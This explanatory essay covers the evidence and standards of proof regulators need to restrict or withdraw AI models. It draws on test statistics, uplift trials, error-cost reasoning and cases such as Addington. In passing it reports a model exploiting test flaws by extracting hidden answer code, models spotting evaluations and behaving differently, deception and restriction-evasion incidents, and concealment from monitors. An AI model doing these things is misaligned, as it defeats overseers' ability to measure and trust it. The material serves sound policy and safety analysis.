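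In 1977 Congress changed the key phrase in the Clean Air Act to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, which confirmed the approach in *Ethyl*. The EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases met this test. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012) and held that the agency did not have to set a numerical threshold of risk first. In February 2026 the EPA revoked the finding, arguing chiefly that the Act had never given it authority over global climate change. States and health and environmental groups have challenged the decision in court, where judges no longer have to defer to the EPA's reading of the Act.

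## What tests of AI models can prove about rare harm

Judges leave most factual findings about risk to the agency, so the agency's evidence matters a great deal. When an AI model has not yet hurt anyone, most of that evidence comes from tests. Tests record what the model did, but a risk-based ground for withdrawing or restricting it concerns the chance that people will be harmed.

### From a test result to a finding of risk

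Suppose testers find that a hosted model correctly explains a difficult step in making a pathogen. To get from this result to a finding of catastrophic risk, an official has to establish five things:

1. The model can do the task in a test.
2. A real user could get the same help despite the safeguards.
3. Someone who wants to cause harm would try.
4. The attempt would succeed and hurt people.
5. Other tools would not have been enough.

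Tests measure the first of these directly, but they measure the second only for the kinds of user and methods of attack that testers try. Experiments can address the fifth by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine or a rival model. The fourth is only partly testable, because researchers can watch novices do harmless laboratory work but cannot let anyone carry out an attack. No test of a model provides evidence about the third, which has to be estimated from intelligence, crime records and judgement.

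AI companies' own safety rules mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that a model's capabilities are only a source of risk. They calculate the risk itself from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt would do. They estimate these figures first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have the model, and take the difference between the two results as the risk that AI adds.

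The risk a model adds depends partly on figures that tests cannot supply, such as how many people attempt an attack. If, for example, ten people a year attempt one and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 1,000. A model that doubles each attacker's chance adds about another 1 in 1,000. If a hundred people make the attempt, the same model adds about 1 in 100. An official could not choose between these two figures even if a laboratory had measured the doubling perfectly.

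The comparison with other tools also depends on which tools count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial comparing how much Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. That comparison is sensible if the legal test is what Beam adds to the models people already have. It would not help Reflection under the FRONTIER Act's exclusion for public information, which does not count rival models as public information.

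The trial's results were not statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the others. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because a very small study can easily miss a real effect.

### What a test without failures proves

Testers often report that a model refused every harmful request they made. The strength of this evidence depends on how many requests they made. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians use as an upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence.

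After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A safeguard that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time, but one that failed 0.5% of the time would pass them all more than a fifth of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

Small failure rates matter because so many people use these models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At 100 million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 100 times a day. Passing 300 trials does not rule out a million failures a day at that volume.

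The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an official has to assume how likely different failure rates were before the test. An official who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs about 700 trials without a failure to conclude that the rate is more likely than not below 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 to conclude that this is 95% likely. A stricter standard of proof therefore means more testing for a developer that has to prove its safeguard meets the threshold. If the authority instead has to prove that the safeguard fails too often, a test without failures does not support its case.

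The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but testers learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one request than from a few. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will receive. Attackers keep changing their requests until one works, and other people can then copy it. A random sample of ordinary conversations would miss these attacks.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* uses three definitions: the narrowest covers only harmful answers, a wider one adds any other answer that is not a refusal, and the widest also adds gibberish. A statute about public safety should use a definition close to the narrowest. Otherwise, an authority could restrict a model for giving a harmless answer when it should have refused.

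Proving that a safeguard can fail takes far less work, because one verified example is enough. The Fable 5 dispute showed that it is harder to establish what such an example adds to an attacker's abilities.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Nobody can run three million trials for every danger, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for each request they test, rather than recording only whether the model gave a harmful answer.

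They then use the most dangerous requests in the sample to project how dangerous the worst request would be in a larger sample. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, ignoring the minus signs, are 13.8 and 9.2, so the second number is two-thirds of the first. If the number keeps shrinking by a third each time the sample grows tenfold, it falls to 6.1 and then 4.1. These correspond to chances of about 1 in 460 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

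This projection uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution, and fit a line to the ten most dangerous requests in the sample.

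Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, mostly using older Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes tested, forecasts of the risk from the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low could persuade an official to leave a dangerous model unrestricted.

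Forecasting the probability of an event that nobody has observed to within a factor of ten is impressive, but that margin of error is wide for applying a legal threshold. If the forecast is 1 in 3,000 and the statute allows action above 1 in 1,000, the true value could easily be on either side of the threshold.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to samples a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests but did not verify this. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not learn from earlier refusals. In most experiments, they measured the chance of a particular harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging whether the whole answer was useful.

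*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a given request. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers often, then correct for how much more likely it was than the original to give each answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, a task that would otherwise take tens of thousands of trials. The estimate doesn't account for how often anyone would send the request.

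*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, testers could find the worst tenth of a model's answers, generate more requests like the ones that produced them, take the worst tenth again and repeat this once more. The final group would represent about one answer in a thousand. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations and doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a regulator could use it on any hosted model.

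Eshra and colleagues have so far applied the method to answers that are far too long or repetitive, not to dangerous instructions. The requests come from a mathematical procedure, and the estimates changed considerably when they altered it. They say the figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. An official who used such a figure in a finding about the public's exposure would therefore be misusing it.

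Methods of this kind can also overestimate the probability of rare events. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the mathematical shortcuts in one type of estimator mainly have this effect. The paper proposes scoring estimators with a rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, or the reverse. Whoever sets the penalties must weigh the two errors, much as a legislature must weigh wrongly withdrawing a safe model against failing to withdraw a dangerous one.

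OpenAI has tried to make test requests more realistic by taking them from real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removed an older model's answers and had a new model answer instead. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts for different kinds of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst were off by a factor of about ten.

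These tests are accurate enough for fairly common faults, but OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur 500 times a day in a service handling 100 million messages daily. The company recommends deliberately attacking the model to find rarer dangers. Such attacks are good at finding a failure, but they do not show how often it would happen.

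Outside testers do not have a company's private conversations, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, 2026) reports that public collections of chats can also give useful forecasts. In OpenAI's comparison, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with public chats and 1.75 with recent private ones. An authority could therefore check a developer's figures on common faults without seeing its users' conversations.

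### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, and it shows how far even a good study is from a legal finding. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus used in research, and measuring RNA.

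Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial did not test whether a user could get past those classifiers.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, so these figures alone do not show that AI helped.

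But too few people succeeded for the comparison to show much. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the success rate without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed such an effect. A developer could truthfully say that the trial found no significant effect, but this would be weak evidence that the models were safe.

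Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect of 1 would mean that AI made no difference, and under the model there was an 85.5% probability that the true effect was above 1. The interval implies nearly the same probability if the logarithm of the effect is assumed to follow a bell curve.

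It is therefore more likely than not that AI gave some help. That finding would meet the preponderance standard if an official accepted the statistical model, but it would not meet a standard that required 95% confidence. The official would also have to defend using an analysis that Hong and colleagues added after the trial because the planned one had too few successes to be informative.

Yet "some help" could mean an increase of 1%. If the ground instead required that a model at least double a novice's chance of success on a typical task, the same bell-curve approximation gives a probability of only about one in seven. The evidence would then fall well short of the preponderance standard, which it meets when the ground requires only "some help".

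Even proof of a doubling would not establish a catastrophic risk. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to set one up and get the materials. They did the steps, some of them simplified, as separate tasks rather than as one project. Nobody made or released a dangerous virus. An official would still have to estimate the number of attempts, successes and victims.

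The trial may also understate the danger from current models because it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a more recent study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that officials should not treat success on computer tasks as evidence of equal success in a laboratory.

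### How scoring rules can decide the outcome

One task in the biology trial shows how a routine statistical choice could decide whether a legal ground is met. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. When Hong and colleagues excluded people who had missed too many sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.

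Both calculations are reasonable. The first counts people who dropped out as failures, so it reflects what happens when a group of novices is offered AI. The second is closer to the effect on someone who keeps going, which might be more relevant to an attacker. If a statute referred only to a "statistically significant" increase, each side could choose the calculation it preferred.

Amazon researchers tried to prevent this by setting a numerical trigger in advance. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an unreleased model or ordinary internet search. The study obtained usable data from 527 participants or teams. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

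Gupta and colleagues counted the model's help as material only if it improved scores by a statistically significant amount equal to at least 10% of the scoring range. It had to do so both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. The researchers also made the significance test stricter because they were comparing many scores, and some would probably have passed by chance otherwise. Errors add up in the same way across a long list of grounds for restricting a model.

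Only the radiological plans met the trigger. However, in each of the four fields, experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instructions as equal to an expert's. A statute that applied to any model that "provides expert-level instructions" would have covered every field, while one that required a material improvement over public tools would have covered only one. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met the trigger in any field.

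Fixing the rule in advance makes it harder for a company or an official to choose a threshold after seeing the results, but the threshold may still be wrong. The 10% figure is a judgement about how much improvement matters. The scores for likely success are experts' predictions, because nobody carried out the plans.

Choosing a rule in advance is also difficult when a model behaves in ways the testers did not expect. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model often exploited flaws in the tests. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

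METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

Suppose a statute let an authority restrict any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Under METR's normal rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the authority discarded the attempts, the best estimate would be above 50 hours, but the interval would run from 13 to 11,400 hours. If the authority counted them as successes, the model would be far above the threshold.

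Each rule has some merit. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring ordinary programming skill. But finding and exploiting a flaw in the test may also take skill, and an attacker would not care whether a model followed the tester's rules.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers reliable. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. This seems a reasonable expert judgement, but it could not satisfy a statute that required a measured time horizon.

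OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says they did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. An authority that relied on such a test would have reason to ask for the underlying data.

### When a test understates the danger

Testers may fail to get a model's best performance, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have analysed photographs of their work. The group with AI had only four hours of training in using it. More practised users might have got better help, but participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

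A model's poor result on a test can reflect the testers' lack of skill as much as the model's limits. An authority could reduce this problem by using experienced testers, giving them the tools a capable attacker would have and allowing many attempts. It should also test the model without its safeguards, to see what an attacker who got past them might achieve, and test the public version to see how hard the safeguards are to get past.

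Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when they do. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, the model labelled as tests almost 100% of those from some traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled as tests 5.1% of the simulations that replayed real conversations, so replaying seems to avoid most of the problem. But real conversations rarely contain the extreme situations that worry governments, and a tester who invents such a situation may make the conversation recognisable as a test again.

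This makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how it was being evaluated, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and disclosed these incidents. It said it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

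That is a sensible caution for researchers, but it would be dangerous as a legal rule, because a developer can never pass if both good and bad results count as evidence of danger. An official who suspects that a model is hiding something should have to support the suspicion with other evidence, such as the model behaving differently when signs that it is being tested are removed.

### Expert estimates and safety cases

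Other industries also regulate failures too rare to observe directly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Verifying this through test flights would take an impractical three billion hours, so engineers work out how parts could fail in combination and calculate the overall risk from each part's failure rate.

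AI researchers can use the same calculation, but they lack most of the data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one of them, they asked nine security experts to estimate how an AI system's scores on two hacking tests would affect the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The experts discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers used AI systems to simulate experts.

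The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. They also disagreed more as the hacking tests got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. In seven of the nine cases, the calculated expected damage was higher with current AI than without it, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. An official could reasonably use such a study to identify which assumption matters most, but not to show that a risk is 1.2 in 1,000 when the legal threshold is 1 in 1,000.

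Experts can also mispredict the results of experiments. Before the biology trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of participants without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The experts overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. One miss does not discredit expert judgement, but an authority should check how well its experts have predicted similar results before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to establish when expert estimates are suitable for advanced AI and what their limits are.

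A more structured way to present this kind of evidence is a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Smaller claims support the overall conclusion, and evidence supports each claim. A safety case suits a law that puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer writes it and an official can look for the weakest claim.

Small doubts add up quickly in such an argument. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of all ten, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. As with separate legal grounds, the combined probability is hard to calculate if several claims rest on the same test.

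*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example with a safety target of 1 in 10,000 and a list of objections that could defeat the example's argument. One objection is that nobody has explained where the target came from or assessed how confident anyone should be that the system meets it. Another is that an AI system might act faster than its human overseers can respond. The list is useful to a regulator, but an official should not treat the 1 in 10,000 target as a measured risk.

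### Real incidents as evidence

A real incident settles some questions that tests leave open. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, investigators know that a user was able and willing to get past the safeguards. They may still have to establish whether the attacker needed the model.

Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to learn from many cases. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a study that used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to identify typical attacks. Experts then picked out the steps that were most costly for attackers, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced that cost. For most other dangers, there is little data on harm traceable to AI.

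The absence of disasters provides some reassurance, but less than people might expect. The 3/*n* rule applies to years as well as trials, so three years without a mass-casualty attack involving AI would give a 95% upper bound of about one attack a year. Showing from history alone that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an attack, and the models and their users would have to stay the same throughout.

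Lesser incidents can help in judging the risk of rare catastrophes. The developer of a hosted model can count the accounts that repeatedly seek help with weapons, and track how often they get past the safeguards and whether they come back after a refusal. These records give some indication of how many people would try to misuse the model, which no laboratory test can measure. The records are incomplete, because some users hide their purpose and companies may miss incidents or fail to report them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot see what people ask the copies running on their own computers.

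## How much proof should be required

Tests, expert estimates and incident records usually give an official a rough probability that a model will do serious harm. Legislators have to decide how high that probability must be before the official may order a withdrawal. One way to set the threshold is to compare the harm from ordering a wrongful withdrawal with the harm from failing to order a necessary one.

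### The error-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe within a year if it stays available. *W* is the cost of a wrongful withdrawal, mostly the value that customers and the developer lose. *M* is the net cost of a missed withdrawal, which is the damage an order would have prevented minus the cost of the order.

Withdrawing the model is a mistake if it was harmless, so the expected cost of error from withdrawal is (1 − *p*) × *W*. The expected cost of error from leaving the model available is *p* × *M*. Withdrawal is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which simplifies to:

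*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *W* is $0.5 billion and *M* is $50 billion. The threshold is 0.5/50.5, or about 1%. An official who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% should withdraw the model, even though it would probably never have hurt anyone.

The usual standards of proof follow from the same formula. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as courts assume in most disputes about money, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At that ratio, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold for the AI model is so low because the feared loss is a hundred times the loss from a mistaken order.

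A statute based on the rule should set a standard of proof for the facts behind the estimate of *p*, such as whether a bypass of the model's safeguards works. In theory the rule needs no separate standard, because *p* already includes every doubt about the evidence, but without one an official could write down 2% with no evidence.

The threshold also depends on what other models can do. If attackers could usually get the same help from a rival model, withdrawing this one might prevent only a fifth of the loss. *M* would then be $10 billion, and the threshold would rise to 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8%. The official who estimated a 2% chance should then leave the model available. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with this reasoning, although the company never put it in these terms.

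Having a milder remedy available also raises the threshold for withdrawal. Suppose that limiting the original model to vetted users would cost $0.05 billion if it proved unnecessary, and would avoid $40 billion of the $50 billion loss. The restriction is then worth ordering if the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.12%. Full withdrawal would cost another $0.45 billion if it proved unnecessary and would avoid the remaining $10 billion of loss, so it is the better choice only above 4.3%. An official who compared withdrawal only with doing nothing would order it at 1%, which is too low if the restriction is available.

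### Why the sums settle less than they seem to

The weak point is *M*, because nobody has data on catastrophes caused by AI models. The threshold would be about 9% if the true figure were $5 billion instead of $50 billion, and 0.1% if it were $500 billion. Two officials who agreed about a model's chance of causing a disaster could therefore disagree about whether to withdraw it, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

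Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because whoever proposes the worst scenario largely determines the result. If $5 billion, $50 billion and $500 billion are equally likely, the average is $185 billion and the threshold is about 0.27%. The largest estimate accounts for 90% of that average. Even an unlikely scenario can dominate the average. Someone who is 99% sure that *M* is $50 billion, but allows a 1% chance that it is $10 trillion, should lower the threshold from 1% to about 0.33%.

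*W* is easier to estimate, since a developer knows its revenue and customers can describe what they would lose. But both figures require someone to put a price on deaths, and neither accounts for who bears each loss, even though the people who die in an attack may never have used the model.

The formula is still useful to a legislature, because anyone who wants a higher or lower threshold has to say which loss they think others have misjudged. It is much less suitable for an official deciding one company's case, because the official could reach almost any answer by changing *M*. Legislators would do better to debate *M* publicly for each type of danger and write the resulting risk threshold into the statute.

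### Precaution, demonstrated harm and the cost of waiting

People disagree about how much evidence governments need partly because they disagree about *M*. Supporters of precaution stress irreversible harm. A company can put a withdrawn model back on the market, but no later order can reverse an epidemic or retrieve published weights. On this view, a government that waits for proof may learn that it should have acted only after it is too late.

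The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger forms. The Rio Declaration, a weaker version that governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". By that standard, a government could act against an AI model on incomplete evidence. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity, so a developer would have to show that its model was safe.

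Others want governments to act only on demonstrated harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples of this view and argues against them. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues had told him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wanted lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the risk estimates themselves, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

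Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is the hardest to answer. An official can test a claim about how often a safeguard fails, but experience within a human lifetime is unlikely to disprove a claim that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%. A government that can withdraw products based on estimates this hard to disprove has very wide power.

Until the first disaster, refusing to estimate the risk has the same practical effect as estimating it at zero. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a failure rate above one in four.

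The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls the choice between these approaches the "evidence dilemma". Governments take a risk either way, because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendation.

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for proof also affects what evidence people collect. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers advise businesses that an engineer's email about a dangerous design may help an opponent in court. If a regulator can act only on strong proof and the developer holds most of the evidence, the developer has a reason not to look for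 dangers or write them down.

Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while "process" rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or hire outside assessors. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think this lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence and place little burden on developers.

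A withdrawal order is among the most substantive forms of regulation. The argument by Casper and colleagues therefore supports a low standard of proof for demanding tests and documents, but not for taking a product away from its users. This also narrows their disagreement with their opponents. They quote an article by seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Both groups could support a law that required testing on slight suspicion and withdrawal only on much stronger evidence.

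They would still disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive and a developer is about to publish the weights. A legislature has to decide in advance whether to allow an order on weaker evidence in that case or accept the risk.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argued that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing" because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. If a government must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve a new medicine nor withhold it, because some patients may die either way.

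An advanced AI model that can find unknown software flaws, for example, could help criminals, but it could also help hospitals and power companies repair those flaws first. Withdrawing it removes both uses. An official who considers only the attackers will underestimate *W*, and the withdrawal might cause the harm it was meant to prevent if it leaves systems open to attack.

Sunstein also explains why precaution seems more helpful than it is. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and often neglect probability when an outcome is frightening. These habits matter for AI because governments tend to respond to dramatic events. An official who has just read about the Hugging Face break-in may overestimate the chance of another such attack and forget a less dramatic risk, such as the flaws that would go unrepaired.

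The Rio version survives most of this criticism because it covers only serious or irreversible damage and asks for measures that are worth their cost. Sunstein himself accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, just as it can justify buying smoke alarms and insurance. In later work he defended narrower forms of precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms. The risks of restricting a model and of leaving it available are also seldom equal. Losing one model for a few months is bad for its customers, but an epidemic that kills thousands is far worse.

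The remaining part of the objection is that the official must count the harm an order would do. The error-cost rule includes that harm in *W*, provided the official counts lost protection as well as lost business. A statute could explicitly require the official to consider what defenders would lose.

### A moderate standard for predictions

Courts already decide how much proof the state needs to restrain people for what they might do. *Addington v. Texas* (1979) began when a mother asked a court to commit her son, Frank Addington, to a state mental hospital indefinitely. He had been in and out of such hospitals for years, and the police had just arrested him for threatening her. Two psychiatrists said he was probably dangerous. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that there was any substantial basis for thinking him probably dangerous.

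The Texas Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit Addington to a mental hospital, while he argued for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the standard between them, clear and convincing evidence. It reasoned that he should not share the risk of error equally with the state when a mistake would hurt him much more. But it also reasoned that proof beyond reasonable doubt suits "specific, knowable facts", and that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet it. Under that standard, the state might never be able to commit anyone, including people who badly needed treatment.

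The justices admitted that they knew of no study comparing how juries apply the three standards, and that the differences might matter little in practice. They thought a higher standard would at least impress on jurors how serious the decision was. Officials are not jurors, but a statute that requires clear and convincing evidence might similarly discourage them from acting on one odd test result.

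*Addington* shows that the law can require strong proof of a prediction without requiring the predicted event to be nearly certain. The psychiatrists said only that Addington was *probably* dangerous. To withdraw or restrict an AI model, an official might similarly need clear and convincing evidence that the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%.

The case doesn't oblige Congress to protect developers in this way. The justices were protecting a person's liberty, and a company that loses a product is not in a comparable position. They also relied on doctors and relatives, who would keep watching the patient and could correct a mistake. An order against a model has no such safeguard unless the statute provides for later review.

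The standard remains controversial. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the justices should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the lower standard violates patients' liberty and harms both their health and public safety. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for AI models would rule out almost every order based on a forecast, since experts nearly always have reasonable doubts about events that have never happened.

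The state sometimes needs less proof of future danger when a past act supports the prediction. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), a court had acquitted a man of trying to steal a jacket by reason of insanity. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the state to confine him indefinitely, although he had proved his insanity only by a preponderance of the evidence. The trial court had found beyond reasonable doubt that he committed a crime, which the Supreme Court said "certainly indicates dangerousness".

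An AI statute could use the same combination. If investigators proved that a model had concealed its actions from a monitor, the authority might need less evidence for its forecast than if it relied on test scores alone. But the proven act in *Jones* was trying to steal a jacket, which is poor evidence that someone will be violent, and some incidents on a statutory list may be equally poor evidence that a model will cause a catastrophe. The lower standard makes sense only if the incident is relevant to the particular danger that officials fear.

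### Moving the burden to the developer

For AI models, the burden of proof will often matter more than the standard of proof. If the risk threshold is 1% and competent experts' estimates of a model's risk range from 0.1% to 5%, the side with the burden of proof loses.

Some developers have voluntarily accepted something like this burden. OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, define a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches it, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. Before establishing that it had, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring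 the model's actions more closely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework requires.

The doubt proved justified on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, it had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to build a working attack on the computer running the browser. If a regulator had needed to prove the capability before acting, OpenAI could have kept using Astra under the old controls for another 25 days.

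Bengio and colleagues describe similar decisions in 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies treated this uncertainty as a reason to add protection, but not to withdraw the models.

Once OpenAI had found the capability, it had to show only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, not that Astra was harmless. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards met this standard. As part of its evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Other safeguards might stop some of the remaining 8.5%, but an outside official could reasonably have asked for better evidence. Under a statutory burden, that official would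 make the decision instead of OpenAI.

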